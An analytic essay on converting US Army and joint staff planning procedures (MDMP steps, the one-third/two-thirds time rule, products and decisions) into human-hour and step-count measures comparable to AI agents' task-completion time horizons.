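# Converting military staff planning into step counts and AI task-horizon equivalents

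## Staff planning and AI time horizons: the two things being compared

In military staff planning, a headquarters turns a mission into written orders for the units under it. US forces follow set procedures with named steps and time budgets. AI agents are AI systems that use tools such as a code editor to carry out tasks of many actions. Evaluators often measure an agent's ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. Planning time and agent ability are thus both given in hours, which raises the question of whether an agent that can do tasks that take a person a working week can also write a brigade's operation order, the full written order for an operation. Three captains from one US brigade staff reported for the Modern War Institute at West Point that their staff wrote three of these orders in about 23 hours each, using AI tools for much of the drafting.

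The 23 hours are for a whole staff, while the working week is for one person working alone, so the shorter time does not by itself mean the answer is yes. The calculations here are original because there seems to be no published method for converting one into the other. Each input has a source or a stated assumption.

### A brigade staff and its orders

A US Army brigade has several thousand soldiers in several battalions. It takes orders from a division, the next headquarters up, and gives orders to its battalions. The colonel in command makes the decisions, and a staff does the preparatory work for them and then turns them into instructions. *Staff Organization and Operations*, a 1997 Army manual that the Army has since replaced, divides the staff into three groups under an executive officer or chief of staff, who runs it day to day. The coordinating staff covers the main fields of personnel,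 intelligence, operations, and logistics. The special staff adds technical experts such as engineers. The personal staff, which includes the chaplain, answers to the commander directly.

Fewer people plan a given order. In the captains' account, a lead plans officer talked through the scheme of maneuver (who moves where, and in what sequence) at a map, while the intelligence and fire support officers interjected with details from their own fields. The operations officer took the analysis through to its briefing, and the section chiefs checked the drafts for errors.

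Staffs mostly produce orders, which come in three types. The *operation order* directs the whole operation. It has five standard paragraphs (situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal), and its annexes, on intelligence or artillery for example, often run much longer than the order itself. A *warning order* gives subordinates early notice so they can start preparing before the plan is complete. A *fragmentary order* is a short order that changes an existing one. The staff also builds products that support these orders, such as the synchronization matrix, a table of what each unit does at each stage of the fight. Staffs also write staff studies, decision papers and briefings, and the U.S. Army gives separate guidance on these in FM 6-0, its manual on staff organization.

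### The seven steps

The military decision-making process (MDMP) is the seven-step procedure that an Army commander and staff use to turn a higher headquarters' order into their own. Headquarters that combine several armed services use a similar procedure, the joint planning process (JPP), which also has seven steps. In both, the staff develops, tests and compares several *courses of action*, or possible ways to carry out the mission.

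| MDMP step | What happens | Main output | JPP step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | The staff takes in the division's order, collects its maps and tools, and divides up the time. | First warning order | Planning initiation |
| 2. Mission analysis | The staff works out what the division requires, what the enemy and terrain permit, and which facts are missing. | Mission statement; second warning order | Mission analysis |
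| 3. Course of action development | The staff devises several ways to carry out the mission. | A sketch and written statement of each | Course of action development |
| 4. Course of action analysis | The staff plays each one through against a simulated enemy. | Refined courses of action; synchronization matrix | Course of action analysis and wargaming |
| 5. Course of action comparison | The staff scores the survivors against criteria it fixed beforehand. | A recommendation | Course of action comparison |
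| 6. Course of action approval | The commander picks one, changes it or sends the staff back. | The approved course of action; third warning order | Course of action approval |
| 7. Orders production | The staff writes up the approved course of action. | Operation order with annexes | Plan or order development |

Measuring this procedure means accounting for both sequential and parallel work. Each step depends on earlier ones, since the staff must develop courses of action before comparing them and cannot finish the final order until the commander has chosen one. Within a step, much of the work happens in parallel. For example, the intelligence section can study the enemy while the logistics section counts fuel. Warning orders also let the battalions begin their own preparations after step 1. The one-third/two-thirds rule limits a headquarters to a third of the available time for its own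 planning, which leaves the rest for the battalions.

The table shows the full procedure, but units short of time often leave steps out, according to the foreword of *Military Decisionmaking Process*, an Army lessons-learned handbook. The foreword, which draws on deployed units and on trainers at the Army's large exercise centers, also describes a significant loss of skill in detailed planning over the previous decade. Anyone giving a length for the MDMP therefore has to say which version the staff carried out.

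The joint procedure has almost the same step names but is used for much larger plans. A joint headquarters may be planning for a war that could come years later or never, with land, sea and air forces and a schedule for moving them across an ocean. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, a commercial guide for officers, groups the seven steps under wider planning functions. The first two steps belong to strategic guidance, in which senior leaders say what they want from the plan, and the rest belong to developing the concept and then the plan itself. The staff consults headquarters above, below and alongside it throughout. At this level of detail, a brigade order and a theater war plan both take seven steps, so the number of named steps doesn't indicate how much work is involved.

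### The time horizon

The AI side of the comparison comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's *time horizon* as the human completion time of tasks at which METR predicts the agent will succeed with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. METR hires skilled people and times them on a set of tasks, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures a task's difficulty in human time, not how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a "two-hour task" is one that takes a capable newcomer two hours without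 inside knowledge of the project. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. The working-week figure comes from press coverage of that update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) credits The Information with the finding that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

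Even on the kinds of tasks used to measure it, a 50% horizon of one working week means that an agent fails about half of the week-long tasks it attempts. A staff that needs the order to be right would use the shorter 80% horizon, or one set at an even higher success rate.

### One job, three lengths

Suppose three officers have to produce a short planning document. The plans officer spends one hour reading the division's order and setting out the problem. The intelligence officer then spends four hours on what the enemy is likely to do, while the logistics officer spends three hours on fuel and ammunition. When both have finished, the commander calls the plans officer away to a two-hour meeting on another matter. After the meeting, the plans officer spends two hours writing the document from the other two officers' work.

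| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed hours | Clock time from the start of the work to its end | 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 9 |
| Person-hours | Hours worked, summed over everyone who took part | 1 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 10 |
| Longest dependent chain | The longest sequence of tasks in which each needs the result of the one before | 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 |

The chain sets the minimum elapsed time, however many people help. If a fourth officer took over some of the logistics work, the document would still take seven hours unless someone found a way to divide the intelligence assessment.

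The measures are close for three officers but differ widely for a full staff. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty people work on a brigade order for all 23 hours. Nobody works that long without a break, but the assumption gives a rough scale of 460 person-hours, or eleven and a half 40-hour weeks. The longest chain of dependent steps cannot exceed the 23 elapsed hours and is probably much shorter. The order therefore fits comfortably within a time horizon of one working week when measured in elapsed time, but is more than eleven times too long when measured in person-hours. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would take about 13 months to grow by that factor. The choice of measure thus makes a difference of about a year of AI progress and is the central problem of the conversion.

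Such a mistake would matter less if the tasks were very short. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and treats the fitted relation as a function that converts human time into AI difficulty. The function is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 5-minute one. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of human time. Most staff products worth delegating take longer than that, so a tenfold error in their human time carries over into the estimate of difficulty.

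Elapsed time is the easiest of the three to rule out, because the plans officer's meeting delayed the document without making it harder to write. But commanders care about elapsed time and staffs record it, as with the 23 hours, so the other two usually have to be estimated from it.

The document is more than one task in METR's sense, because some of the work can be done independently. METR defines tasks as "coherent, self-contained units of work" that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. It counts a thousand one-hour math problems, for example, as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The logistics officer's three hours split off just as easily, since a second agent could do that work at the same time without knowing anything about the intelligence work. If the document were a single task, ten hours would be the right figure, because METR times people who work alone, and one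 officer doing all three jobs would need about ten hours, or more if that officer had to learn logistics along the way.

Whether the remaining seven-hour chain is a single task depends on what passes between the officers. If the plans officer can write from the intelligence officer's finished assessment without asking anything further, the chain splits at the handovers into tasks of one, four and two hours, and the hardest task for an agent is the four-hour one. But writing the plan may expose a gap in the assessment, and closing that gap may change the plan, which may raise a new question about the enemy. The seven hours are then a single task, similar to METR's example of a truly long task, debugging a complex system, where each fix brings up problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

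The figure to compare with a time horizon is therefore the *task-horizon equivalent*, the time a human needs for the longest piece of staff work that forms one coherent task by the benchmark's definition. For the three officers it is four hours or seven, depending on how clean the handovers are. For a brigade order it has to be found by examining the actual work. Dividing the work into smaller pieces lowers the figure but does not make the order safe, because an error in an early piece carries into everything built on it.

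### Who wants the figure

Officers are already deciding which work to hand to AI. The brigade that took 23 hours per order used AI tools to extract tasks from the division's order and write first drafts, and kept course of action development for the commander and planners. The captains justify this split by citing doctrine, under which the commander owns the judgment and the staff owns the supporting labor. Doctrine establishes who is responsible for a product, but not how often an agent will get it right. An officer with a task-horizon equivalent for each piece of work could at least see which pieces are well inside an agent's horizon and which are near its edge.

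The figure also matters for the size of staffs. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that the US should replace its large headquarters with smaller ones built around AI agents. They compare three designs and prefer one they call Adaptive. (The Pentagon's AI office supported the work, and Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI, an AI company.) They argue partly that decisions that took days would take minutes. That speedup is measured in elapsed time, but a smaller headquarters also has fewer person-hours, so cutting staff is safe only if agents can do the particular tasks those people did.

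Evaluators start from measurements and want to know whether they apply to a command post, the field headquarters where a staff works. METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, and it found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Judgment is a particular weak point. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). At the research group Epoch AI, Hong tried six models on the group's own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

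Some of the work in an operation order is easy to check, and some is not. A reader can check whether a draft lists every task in the division's order or whether its phase lines match the map, and this work resembles the tasks on which agents score best. There is no such check for whether the brigade should commit its reserve early, and the staff may learn only in the fight whether it chose well. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore better evidence about the first kind of work than the second, even when both would take a person the same number of hours.

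## Planning timelines in doctrine: the one-third/two-thirds rule and joint planning cycles

The easiest hours to find for staff planning are the time budgets in U.S. Army manuals, which are set before work begins. These budgets come from the one-third/two-thirds rule, which limits a headquarters to one third of the available time and leaves the rest to its subordinate units. The Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020), a handbook of checklists and planning tables, measures the available time from receipt of the mission to the start of the operation and treats the subordinate units' two thirds as a minimum. The headquarters' planning time runs from receipt of the mission until it issues its own operation order.

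The guide is older than the Army's current planning manual, FM 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022). FM 5-0 replaced several chapters of an earlier manual, including the one from which the guide took its advice on saving time. The rule did not change, and the U.S. Army's *Training fact sheet* (2023) cites FM 5-0 for the same fractions.

The rule protects preparation time for the units that do the fighting. A battalion cannot finish its plan until it knows the brigade's, and it then has to inspect equipment, rehearse and move. Every hour the brigade spends on its own order leaves the battalion less time for this work. Subordinate units also discover many mistakes during their share of the time. Pitts (2025), in *Planning*, recalls one from when he coached units at Hohenfels, an Army training center in Germany. An airborne battalion had reached the end of its rehearsal for a night attack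 when a company commander asked in what order the four companies, all using the same route, would enter the objective. Nobody had planned this, so the senior officers improvised an answer and left, and the company commanders stayed behind to divide up the objective. Without the rehearsal, they would have discovered the gap during the attack.

### The shares for each step

Pitts, a retired colonel, cites FM 5-0 for allotting 30% of planning time to mission analysis and 20% to course of action development. The staff guide gives the same two figures and adds 30% for course of action analysis, comparison and approval together, and 20% for orders production. A rougher table elsewhere in the guide allots 30–35% to the larger blocks and 15–20% to the smaller ones. Receipt of mission has no separate share, so the mission analysis share presumably covers it. The guide also converts the shares into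 times for several amounts of warning, four of which appear below in hours and minutes.

| Step | Share | 8 hours to execution | 24 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | 30% | 0:45 | 2:24 | 7:12 | 9:36 |
| Course of action development | 20% | 0:30 | 1:36 | 4:48 | 6:24 |
| Course of action analysis, comparison and approval | 30% | 0:45 | 2:24 | 7:12 | 9:36 |
| Orders production | 20% | 0:30 | 1:36 | 4:48 | 6:24 |
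| Headquarters' total | | 2:30 | 8:00 | 24:00 | 32:00 |

In the 72-hour case, suppose a brigade receives its division's order at 6 a.m. on Monday for an attack at 6 a.m. on Thursday. The brigade has 24 hours to plan, so its order is due at 6 a.m. on Tuesday. Mission analysis takes 7.2 hours and ends at 1:12 p.m. The staff then has until 6 p.m. to develop courses of action, and until 1:12 a.m. to play them through, compare them and get a decision from the commander. It writes the order in the remaining 4.8 hours.

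On this schedule the staff tests its plan late in the evening and the commander chooses after midnight. Pitts found much the same in practice. The wargame usually happened in the middle of the night, and tired participants soon answered each turn with "no change." The guide gives the example of an order briefing that the rule would put at 2 a.m., when the subordinate commanders also need a few hours to travel there and back. It advises planners to adjust the timeline for such problems and for rest.

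### Lower headquarters and warning orders

Each headquarters applies the rule to the time left by the headquarters above it. If every level in the 72-hour example uses exactly a third of its available time, the hours are divided as follows.

| Headquarters | Time left when its order arrives | Own planning time | Time left for units below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade | 72 h | 24 h | 48 h |
| Battalion | 48 h | 16 h | 32 h |
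| Company | 32 h | 10 h 40 min | 21 h 20 min |
| Platoon | 21 h 20 min | 7 h 7 min | 14 h 13 min |

Planning time falls by a third at each level down, so a division that left its brigade 72 hours would have started with 108. When the warning is short, the lower levels have very little time. *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* (Perez, 2025) describes a mechanized infantry company that has three hours before it must move. Its commander has one hour to complete a plan, and by the same arithmetic a platoon leader would then have 40 minutes. Perez, a major at the Center for Army Lessons Learned, still insists that commanders follow the rule as far as they can.

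The table assumes that each headquarters starts planning only when the order from above arrives. Warning orders let subordinates start earlier. The first goes out at the end of receipt of mission and tells subordinates at least the type of operation, the general location, an outline of the enemy situation, the higher headquarters' mission and intent, an initial timeline and any movement to begin at once. The guide recommends sending this warning quickly rather than polishing it, since a spoken warning now, with the text to follow, saves more time than a written one in an hour. Two more follow as the plan develops. Army writers call the result *parallel planning*, in which two or more levels plan the same operation at nearly the same time. In *collaborative planning*, they also work together in real time.

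In the Monday example, the brigade's second warning order would reach the battalions at about 1:12 p.m., when mission analysis ends. A battalion whose own order is due at 10 p.m. on Tuesday, 40 hours after the brigade first got the mission, would then have nearly 33 hours to plan, about twice the 16 hours in the table. Observers could therefore report either 16 or 33 hours of planning for the same order, depending on which event they count as the start.

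The battalion gains the extra hours by working from a plan that the brigade commander hasn't approved. The Army's training fact sheet advises subordinate staffs in this position to concentrate on the course of action that seems most likely to be approved, and warns that parallel planning needs frequent communication between levels. If a staff guesses wrong, it has to redo some of the work, so parallel planning can shorten elapsed hours while adding person-hours.

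### A budget, with the work left out

This calculation divides the time until the operation starts by three and multiplies the result by fixed shares, regardless of how much work the order requires. If the enemy moves sooner than expected and the brigade has 24 hours instead of 72, its planning time falls from 24 hours to 8, even if the terrain and its battalions are the same. In the guide's table, the time for mission analysis ranges from 45 minutes to 9 hours 36 minutes, a nearly thirteenfold difference.

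A *human baseline* is the measured time that a qualified person needs for a task under the same conditions as the AI. To get one, an evaluator defines the finished product and records how long people take to produce it. Army planners instead fix the time and accept the best product the staff can finish within it. If an evaluator used the Army's hours as a human baseline, mission analysis would seem nearly four doublings harder with 96 hours' warning than with 8, and an AI agent's predicted chance of success would fall, only because the staff had more time. Fithian found that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling above 30 minutes, so this error is serious for anything longer than the shortest case.

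The guide's times are better read as upper limits than as estimates. With 48 hours to execution, for example, the guide allows "no more than" 3 hours 12 minutes for course of action development. It describes these timelines as generic, and commanders are expected to adjust them to the mission, the enemy and the troops available.

Staffs are also supposed to keep some planning time free. One technique in the guide is to set aside 25% for contingencies and delays. For the brigade with 72 hours, that cuts planning time from 24 hours to 18 and mission analysis from 7.2 hours to 5.4. Another technique is for units without dedicated planners, whose officers also have to run the current fight. It leaves three to four hours between steps for other duties. Even with gaps only between the four blocks in the table, this would take 9 to 12 of the 24 hours and leave 12 to 15 for planning. Gaps between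 all seven steps would take at least 18 hours and possibly all 24.

The difference between a time budget and the work done within it is easiest to see when the budget runs to months. Army commanders publish annual training guidance, which sets priorities and schedules for the coming training year, and the training fact sheet gives a timetable for it that roughly follows the one-third/two-thirds rule. A brigade publishes nine months before the year starts, its battalions six months before and their companies four months before. A battalion therefore has three of the nine months to produce its guidance, and a company has two of the six, which is a third in each case. The company's two months set the deadline for its guidance and are not an estimate of how much work the commander needs to do to write it.

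Staffs can also exceed their time budget. Pitts found that the staffs he observed at the training centers were all newly formed and going through the MDMP for the first or second time. They were inefficient and lacked standard procedures and ready-made templates, so their subordinates consistently got less than the promised two thirds of the time. A 24-hour ceiling therefore doesn't guarantee that a brigade finished in 24 hours, and its actual times have to come from observation, as in the exercises and experiments below.

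Staffs do some of the planning work before a mission arrives. Staff sections keep *running estimates*, continuously updated records of the facts and assumptions in their own fields, so much of what mission analysis needs already exists when the mission comes. According to the guide, staffs often begin planning before the higher headquarters has an approved order. At company level, Perez recommends working out a set of standard maneuvers in training. A commander who then announces a movement to contact (an advance to find the enemy) with two platoons forward and one behind has given the platoon leaders an initial plan and told each of them which three drills to rehearse. The announcement takes seconds because the company has already spent days training on the maneuver. An AI agent that got only the announcement, without the company's written procedures, would face a much longer task than the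 commander did.

If a staff keeps to the rule, the doctrinal figure is an upper limit on the hours between receiving one order and issuing the next, and so on the longest chain of dependent work in that period. It doesn't limit the task-horizon equivalent, because mission analysis may be a single task that a staff can split only by talking constantly. If four officers spend 7.2 hours on parts that keep affecting one another, one officer doing the whole analysis could need up to 28.8 hours. The human time to compare with an AI's task horizon could then be well above the team's limit.

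### Do short timelines change the task?

One could defend the doctrinal figures by arguing that a time budget measures the size of the job that fits within it, so a staff with 8 hours is doing a smaller job than a staff with 24. Army writers' work supports this argument, since they rank time above every other factor in determining how detailed a plan can be. *Integración de la Inteligencia Artificial en la planificación*, an essay on using AI in the MDMP, adds that the seven steps often take more time than a staff has, so the staff considers fewer possible enemy and friendly actions. On this view, producing a 2.5-hour order and producing a 24-hour order are largely different tasks, even though both products are called orders.

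Much of this is right, and it means the 2.5 hours can't be treated as proof that a brigade order takes 2.5 hours of work. But although too little time makes a plan less detailed, ample time doesn't seem to reliably add detail. Pitts watched an airborne rifle battalion carry out an airfield seizure for which its staff had written the order weeks in advance. The planners were graduates of the Army's career course and staff college, and an experienced commander had approved their work. They had planned the parachute drop in detail, but for the seizure itself they had little more than a route to the airfield and a circle around it. The commander couldn't control the fight or estimate how much of the airfield his troops had cleared. In the review afterwards, Pitts gave the commander and staff time to draw the plan they wished they had used, and in 15 minutes they had a much better course of action.

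Those 15 minutes can't serve as a human baseline, because the officers had already fought over the ground and knew what had gone wrong, while METR's task lengths are based on people new to the task. The officers also produced only a course of action, which is much less than a full order with its annexes. Still, the case shows that weeks of calendar time had produced very little planning of the part that mattered. Pitts also writes that the longer a staff plans, the more unnecessary detail it adds, until the plan depends on events unfolding exactly as written.

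A conversion should define the product before assigning it hours. "A brigade operation order" is too loose a definition, but evaluators could time the production of an order built on one course of action, with annexes for intelligence, fires and sustainment. Producing the same order from three courses of action is a different, larger task. Commanders already specify their products this way when they are short of time. The guide's initial guidance form has spaces for the number of courses of action, how to abbreviate the process, and what not to waste time on.

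### What the shortcuts remove

Army doctrine gives five techniques for saving time, which the guide takes from the older manual. They cut different things, as the table below shows. The last column is an inference from how each technique works and has no source in doctrine.

| Technique | What changes | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| More involvement by the commander | The commander makes decisions during the work and skips the detailed briefing. | Fewer elapsed hours; nearly the same analysis |
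| Fewer courses of action | The staff develops and tests one or two possibilities. | Fewer person-hours; a shorter chain if the same officers would have developed the others in turn |
| More parallel planning | Subordinates start from warning orders and early intelligence products. | Fewer elapsed hours across all levels; possibly more person-hours |
| More collaborative planning | Several headquarters plan together in real time. | Fewer elapsed hours; more people busy at once |
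| Liaison officers | A representative at the higher headquarters passes news back as it appears. | Less waiting; little change in the work |

Cutting the number of courses of action is the only technique that clearly makes the staff's task smaller, and the guide says it saves the most time. In the extreme case, the commander directs a single course of action, designed against what the enemy will most likely do, with *branches* (prepared variations) for other possibilities. The commander plays it through mentally and hands it to the staff to refine. The goal is an acceptable plan rather than the best available one, and the guide reserves the method for when time is severely limited. The commander still normally needs ten officers to help develop the plan, from intelligence and operations to engineering and electromagnetic warfare. If all ten worked for the full half hour that the 8-hour timeline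 allows for course of action development, they would spend five person-hours, which is a small fraction of what a full staff would spend but ten times the elapsed time.

The commander's experience accounts for much of the time saved. A directed course of action is often intuitive, so one person's judgment replaces a wargame that the staff would otherwise carry out step by step and record. An AI agent that drafted the rest of the order would have an easier task because it would take the commander's choice as given. If the agent had to choose the course of action itself, the few minutes that the commander needed would badly understate the difficulty of its task.

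According to *Military Decisionmaking Process*, most trainers at the Army's large exercise centers agree that skipping any step when time is short often reduces mission success, and that early errors cause more trouble as planning goes on. A directed course of action comes close to skipping a step, because a staff with one option has nothing to compare. The guide recommends shortening the steps instead and issuing warning orders exactly as in the full process. The Army has a separate, quicker procedure for changes during a battle, the *rapid decision-making and synchronization process*, which a commander can also choose at the outset if there isn't time for the full MDMP.

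The conversion should treat a shortened planning process as a separate task with its own human time. Timing staffs as they produce orders from a single directed course of action gives a valid measurement for that task, but multiplying the result by three would not give the time for the full process.

### Joint planning cycles

The one-third/two-thirds rule can't be applied to a joint plan for a war with no date, because there is no fixed amount of time to divide, but the planning steps are the same as in a crisis. The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* (JP 5-0) dropped the older terms "deliberate" and "crisis action" planning because both use the same process. An article from NDU Press (2017), the National Defense University's publisher, likewise describes one sequence for long-term campaigns, contingencies (possible future events) and crises. They differ in timing.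 Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, staffs prepare campaign and contingency plans outside a crisis, on a timeline that external events generally do not drive.

Joint doctrine seems to have no counterpart to the Army's table of hours per step. As a working assumption, a full contingency plan takes about a year of calendar time, and a crisis plan takes days to weeks, depending on how soon leaders need options.

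Part of the year goes to reviews, mainly *in-progress reviews*, a series of discussions in which civilian and military leaders go over a plan while the staff is still developing it. The Lightning Press' *Joint Operation Planning* lists typical topics: planning assumptions, the roles of other agencies and countries, objectives, capability shortfalls, acceptable risk, and decisions that only the Secretary of Defense can make. Plans that the Pentagon's top-level guidance documents require generally go to the Secretary, while a plan that a combatant commander (the head of a regional or functional joint command) has ordered may need only that commander's review. The joint planning and execution community, the organizations that take part in making and carrying out joint plans, also reviews plans. An instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2011) covers the two kinds of review in separate enclosures.

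There seems to be no public figure for the share of a plan's calendar time that goes to review and waiting, so anyone converting months into hours has to assume one. They also have to assume how much of their time planners spend on the plan, since most staff officers have other work. A person who works 40 hours a week for 52 weeks works 2,080 hours. The three cases below use invented shares to show how much the estimate in hours depends on them.

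| Assumption | Light use of the year | Middle case | Heavy use of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the calendar spent in review or waiting | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/10 |
| Share of the remaining time that a planner gives to this plan | 1/4 | 1/2 | all |
| Hours per planner in one year | 260 | 693 | 1,872 |

All three figures describe a "one-year plan," yet the largest is more than seven times the smallest. Each counts one planner's hours. The person-hours for the whole plan depend on the size of the team, and the longest dependent chain depends on how much of the work the team can split up, which can't be determined from the calendar.

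Waiting does not make the planning more difficult, just as the plans officer's meeting did not in the three-officer example. But reviews can add work, because they exist partly to influence the plan. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)* notes that headquarters repeat steps 4 to 7 as often as they need to fit new requirements into the plan. A review that changes a planning assumption in month eight may send the staff back to wargaming, and the officer or agent who resumes the work has to know why the earlier version looked as it did. In that case, the work between reviews is not a series of short, independent tasks.

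In a crisis, elapsed time can understate the work, with several days containing far more than one person could do in that time, whereas a peacetime year usually contains much less than a year of work on the plan. Headquarters may carry out the joint steps simultaneously in a crisis, and supporting commands often run the whole process at the same time as the command they support. Crisis planning also does not always have a clear finish, because mission analysis, once begun, continues until the operation is over.

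Army divisions have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* describes what a division's plans cell does after it publishes the base order in large-scale combat operations. The cell repeats the MDMP while the division fights, and a second cell refines the plan day by day. Dividing the plans cell's total hours by the number of orders it issues would therefore mix time spent on the base order with time spent on later changes. A usable human time for a division or joint plan has to be measured between named products, for instance from receipt of the higher headquarters' order to the first approved plan.

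## What counts as a step in a staff procedure

The hours between two named products show how long a staff worked, but an AI agent's chance of finishing the same work also depends on how many separate things it has to get right. The conversion therefore needs a step count as well as a time. Here, a *step* is a unit of work with its own output that someone can judge right or wrong. Army writers use the word more loosely, and producing the same brigade order can take seven steps or several hundred, depending on how finely one divides the work.

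### From seven steps to hundreds

The coarsest count is the seven named steps, from receipt of mission to orders production. Each contains smaller steps, and mission analysis has the most. It had 11 in an earlier Army procedure, the tactical decision-making process. It had 17 in the 1997 manual *Staff Organization and Operations* and in the 2005 edition of the planning manual, FM 5-0, and 18 in the 2014 edition of FM 6-0.

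The lists of 17 and 18 share 15 items. The later list drops the separate approval of the mission statement and a final review of facts and assumptions. It adds a problem statement, criteria for evaluating courses of action, and themes and messages for outside audiences. According to the U.S. Army's *MDMP & Risk* (2025), the initial risk estimate lists the most important risks to the mission and the force, the problem statement puts the same risks into a narrative, and the evaluation criteria list them again in a form that helps pick the best plan. The same people should write all three together. Two of the three additions therefore restate an item already on the list, so the higher count doesn't show that staffs did more analysis in 2014 than in 2005.

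These editions are all out of date. The Army rescinded FM 5-0 in 2012 and brought it back in 2022, according to the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*. The U.S. Army paper on division planning also cites a November 2024 edition. Anyone who quotes a number of sub-steps should give the manual and year.

Some of a staff procedure's length is formality. Vego (2018) writes in *The Bureaucratization of the U.S. Military Decisionmaking Process* that commanders traditionally made combat decisions with an "estimate of the situation," a term that highlights the commander's central role. One experienced person making such an estimate may face the same problem as a staff working through 18 items.

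The manual leaves much of the list of products open, although products look easier to count than activities because a document either exists or doesn't. Scott (2024), in *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)*, points out that the 2022 FM 5-0 gives each phase's outputs only in broad terms, and that a unit's own written procedures have to supply the detail. For example, they can require the logistics officer to give the operations officer the location, task, purpose, trigger and orientation of each supply node in time for the course of action statement. They can also require a first version of the synchronization matrix during course of action development. A brigade with such rules has a longer list of products than one without them, even if both write equally good orders.

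Counting only the main outputs gives a rough total. With three courses of action, a staff produces 15 items: three warning orders, a mission statement, three course-of-action sketches, three course-of-action statements, three synchronization matrices, a recommendation and the final order. With a single directed course of action, which needs no recommendation, the total falls to eight. It can fall to seven during a fast-moving fight, since the U.S. Army paper advises divisions to merge the second and third warning orders. Counting each annex separately could add a dozen or more.

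The commander's decisions are fewer. Pitts lists three rounds of guidance that doctrine expects: on receipt of the higher headquarters' order, after mission analysis, and before the order becomes final. Approving the mission statement, the course of action and the finished order brings the total to six. These are decisions about the plan, which must also prepare the commander to make decisions during the fight, such as when to switch from defending against the enemy's most likely attack to defending against the most dangerous one. Pitts advises staffs to agree on the three to five most likely decisions and develop those. But when he asked one battalion's intelligence officer, operations officer and executive officer what their commander's likely decisions were, he got three different answers.

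The count rises fastest in the synchronization matrix, whose rows are usually staff functions and whose columns are critical events or periods of time. A division normally has six functions (maneuver, intelligence, fires, sustainment, protection, and command and control), so a matrix for a three-day operation has 18 cells with one column per day, or 30 if the staff uses five critical events as columns instead. The U.S. Army paper recommends that a second planning cell then refine the matrix into an execution matrix in two-hour or four-hour blocks, which gives 216 or 108 cells for the same three days.

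A cell can hold more than one decision. Pitts describes a battalion whose mortars ran out of ammunition because nobody had planned when to send the resupply forward. The staff could have planned to send it when the lead company crossed a certain line, two hours after the attack began, or once the mortars had fired on two particular targets. Each is a defensible entry, and choosing among them requires judgment about how the fight will go.

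A software agent's individual actions are the finest unit, since each call to a tool leaves a line in its log. Suppose a division's order has a main body and nine annexes, which together contain 60 tasks for the brigade. One agent opens the ten files and writes the full list of tasks in a single action, which takes 11 actions in all. Another opens the ten files, adds the tasks one at a time and then checks each against the original, which takes 130. The two lists may be identical. The number of actions in a log always depends on how the agent works, so it can't be used as the number of steps in the job.

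| Level of detail | Count | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Named steps | 7 | Army doctrine |
| Sub-steps of mission analysis alone | 11, 17 or 18 | Successive Army procedures |
| Main products | 15 with three courses of action; 8 with one | Count of the main outputs |
| Commander's decisions about the plan | 6 | Guidance listed by Pitts, plus three approvals |
| Decisions prepared for the fight | 3 to 5 | Pitts |
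| Matrix cells for a three-day operation | 18 by day; 216 in two-hour blocks | Time blocks from the U.S. Army paper, times six functions |
| Agent actions to list the division's tasks | 11 or 130 | Invented example |

### Three tests for a step

A step count helps predict an agent's reliability only if each step is something the agent can succeed or fail at. Three tests together come close to ensuring this. The work must have its own output, a qualified person must be able to tell whether that output is defective before anyone builds on it, and later work must depend on the output.

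The first test excludes reading the division's order, the opening item in the manuals' lists. Reading is necessary, but its results appear only in the lists of tasks, constraints and facts that follow. The test also counts the three risk products as one step, because a staff that misses a risk in the first will miss it in the other two.

Army trainers already apply something like the second test. Their *training and evaluation outlines* break a collective task, such as conducting the MDMP, into performance steps that an observer marks GO or NO-GO. An AI evaluator would want the same format of named items, each with a mark. But an observer can mark whether a staff did something more easily than whether it did it well. In one of Pitts's examples, the division's order tells a unit to cross a river. An inexperienced staff writes "conduct river crossing" on its list of tasks. A more experienced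 staff also works out where the river is narrow enough and the banks firm enough for a bridge, and whether the crossing comes early or late in the advance. Both staffs have listed the task and could earn a GO for it, but only the second has helped its commander, so the outline would need a further item for the analysis.

Trainers can also divide the work by something other than the seven steps. *Development of the COBRAS III Performance Objectives*, an Army research product from the late 1990s for a brigade and battalion staff exercise, has objectives for parallel planning, clearing artillery fire, managing reconnaissance and using logistics estimates. Parallel planning runs through the whole procedure, and its materials take up 22 pages, compared with nine for clearing fire. These objectives suit an exercise meant to improve cooperation, but they would be awkward as sequential steps because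 a staff works on several of them at once.

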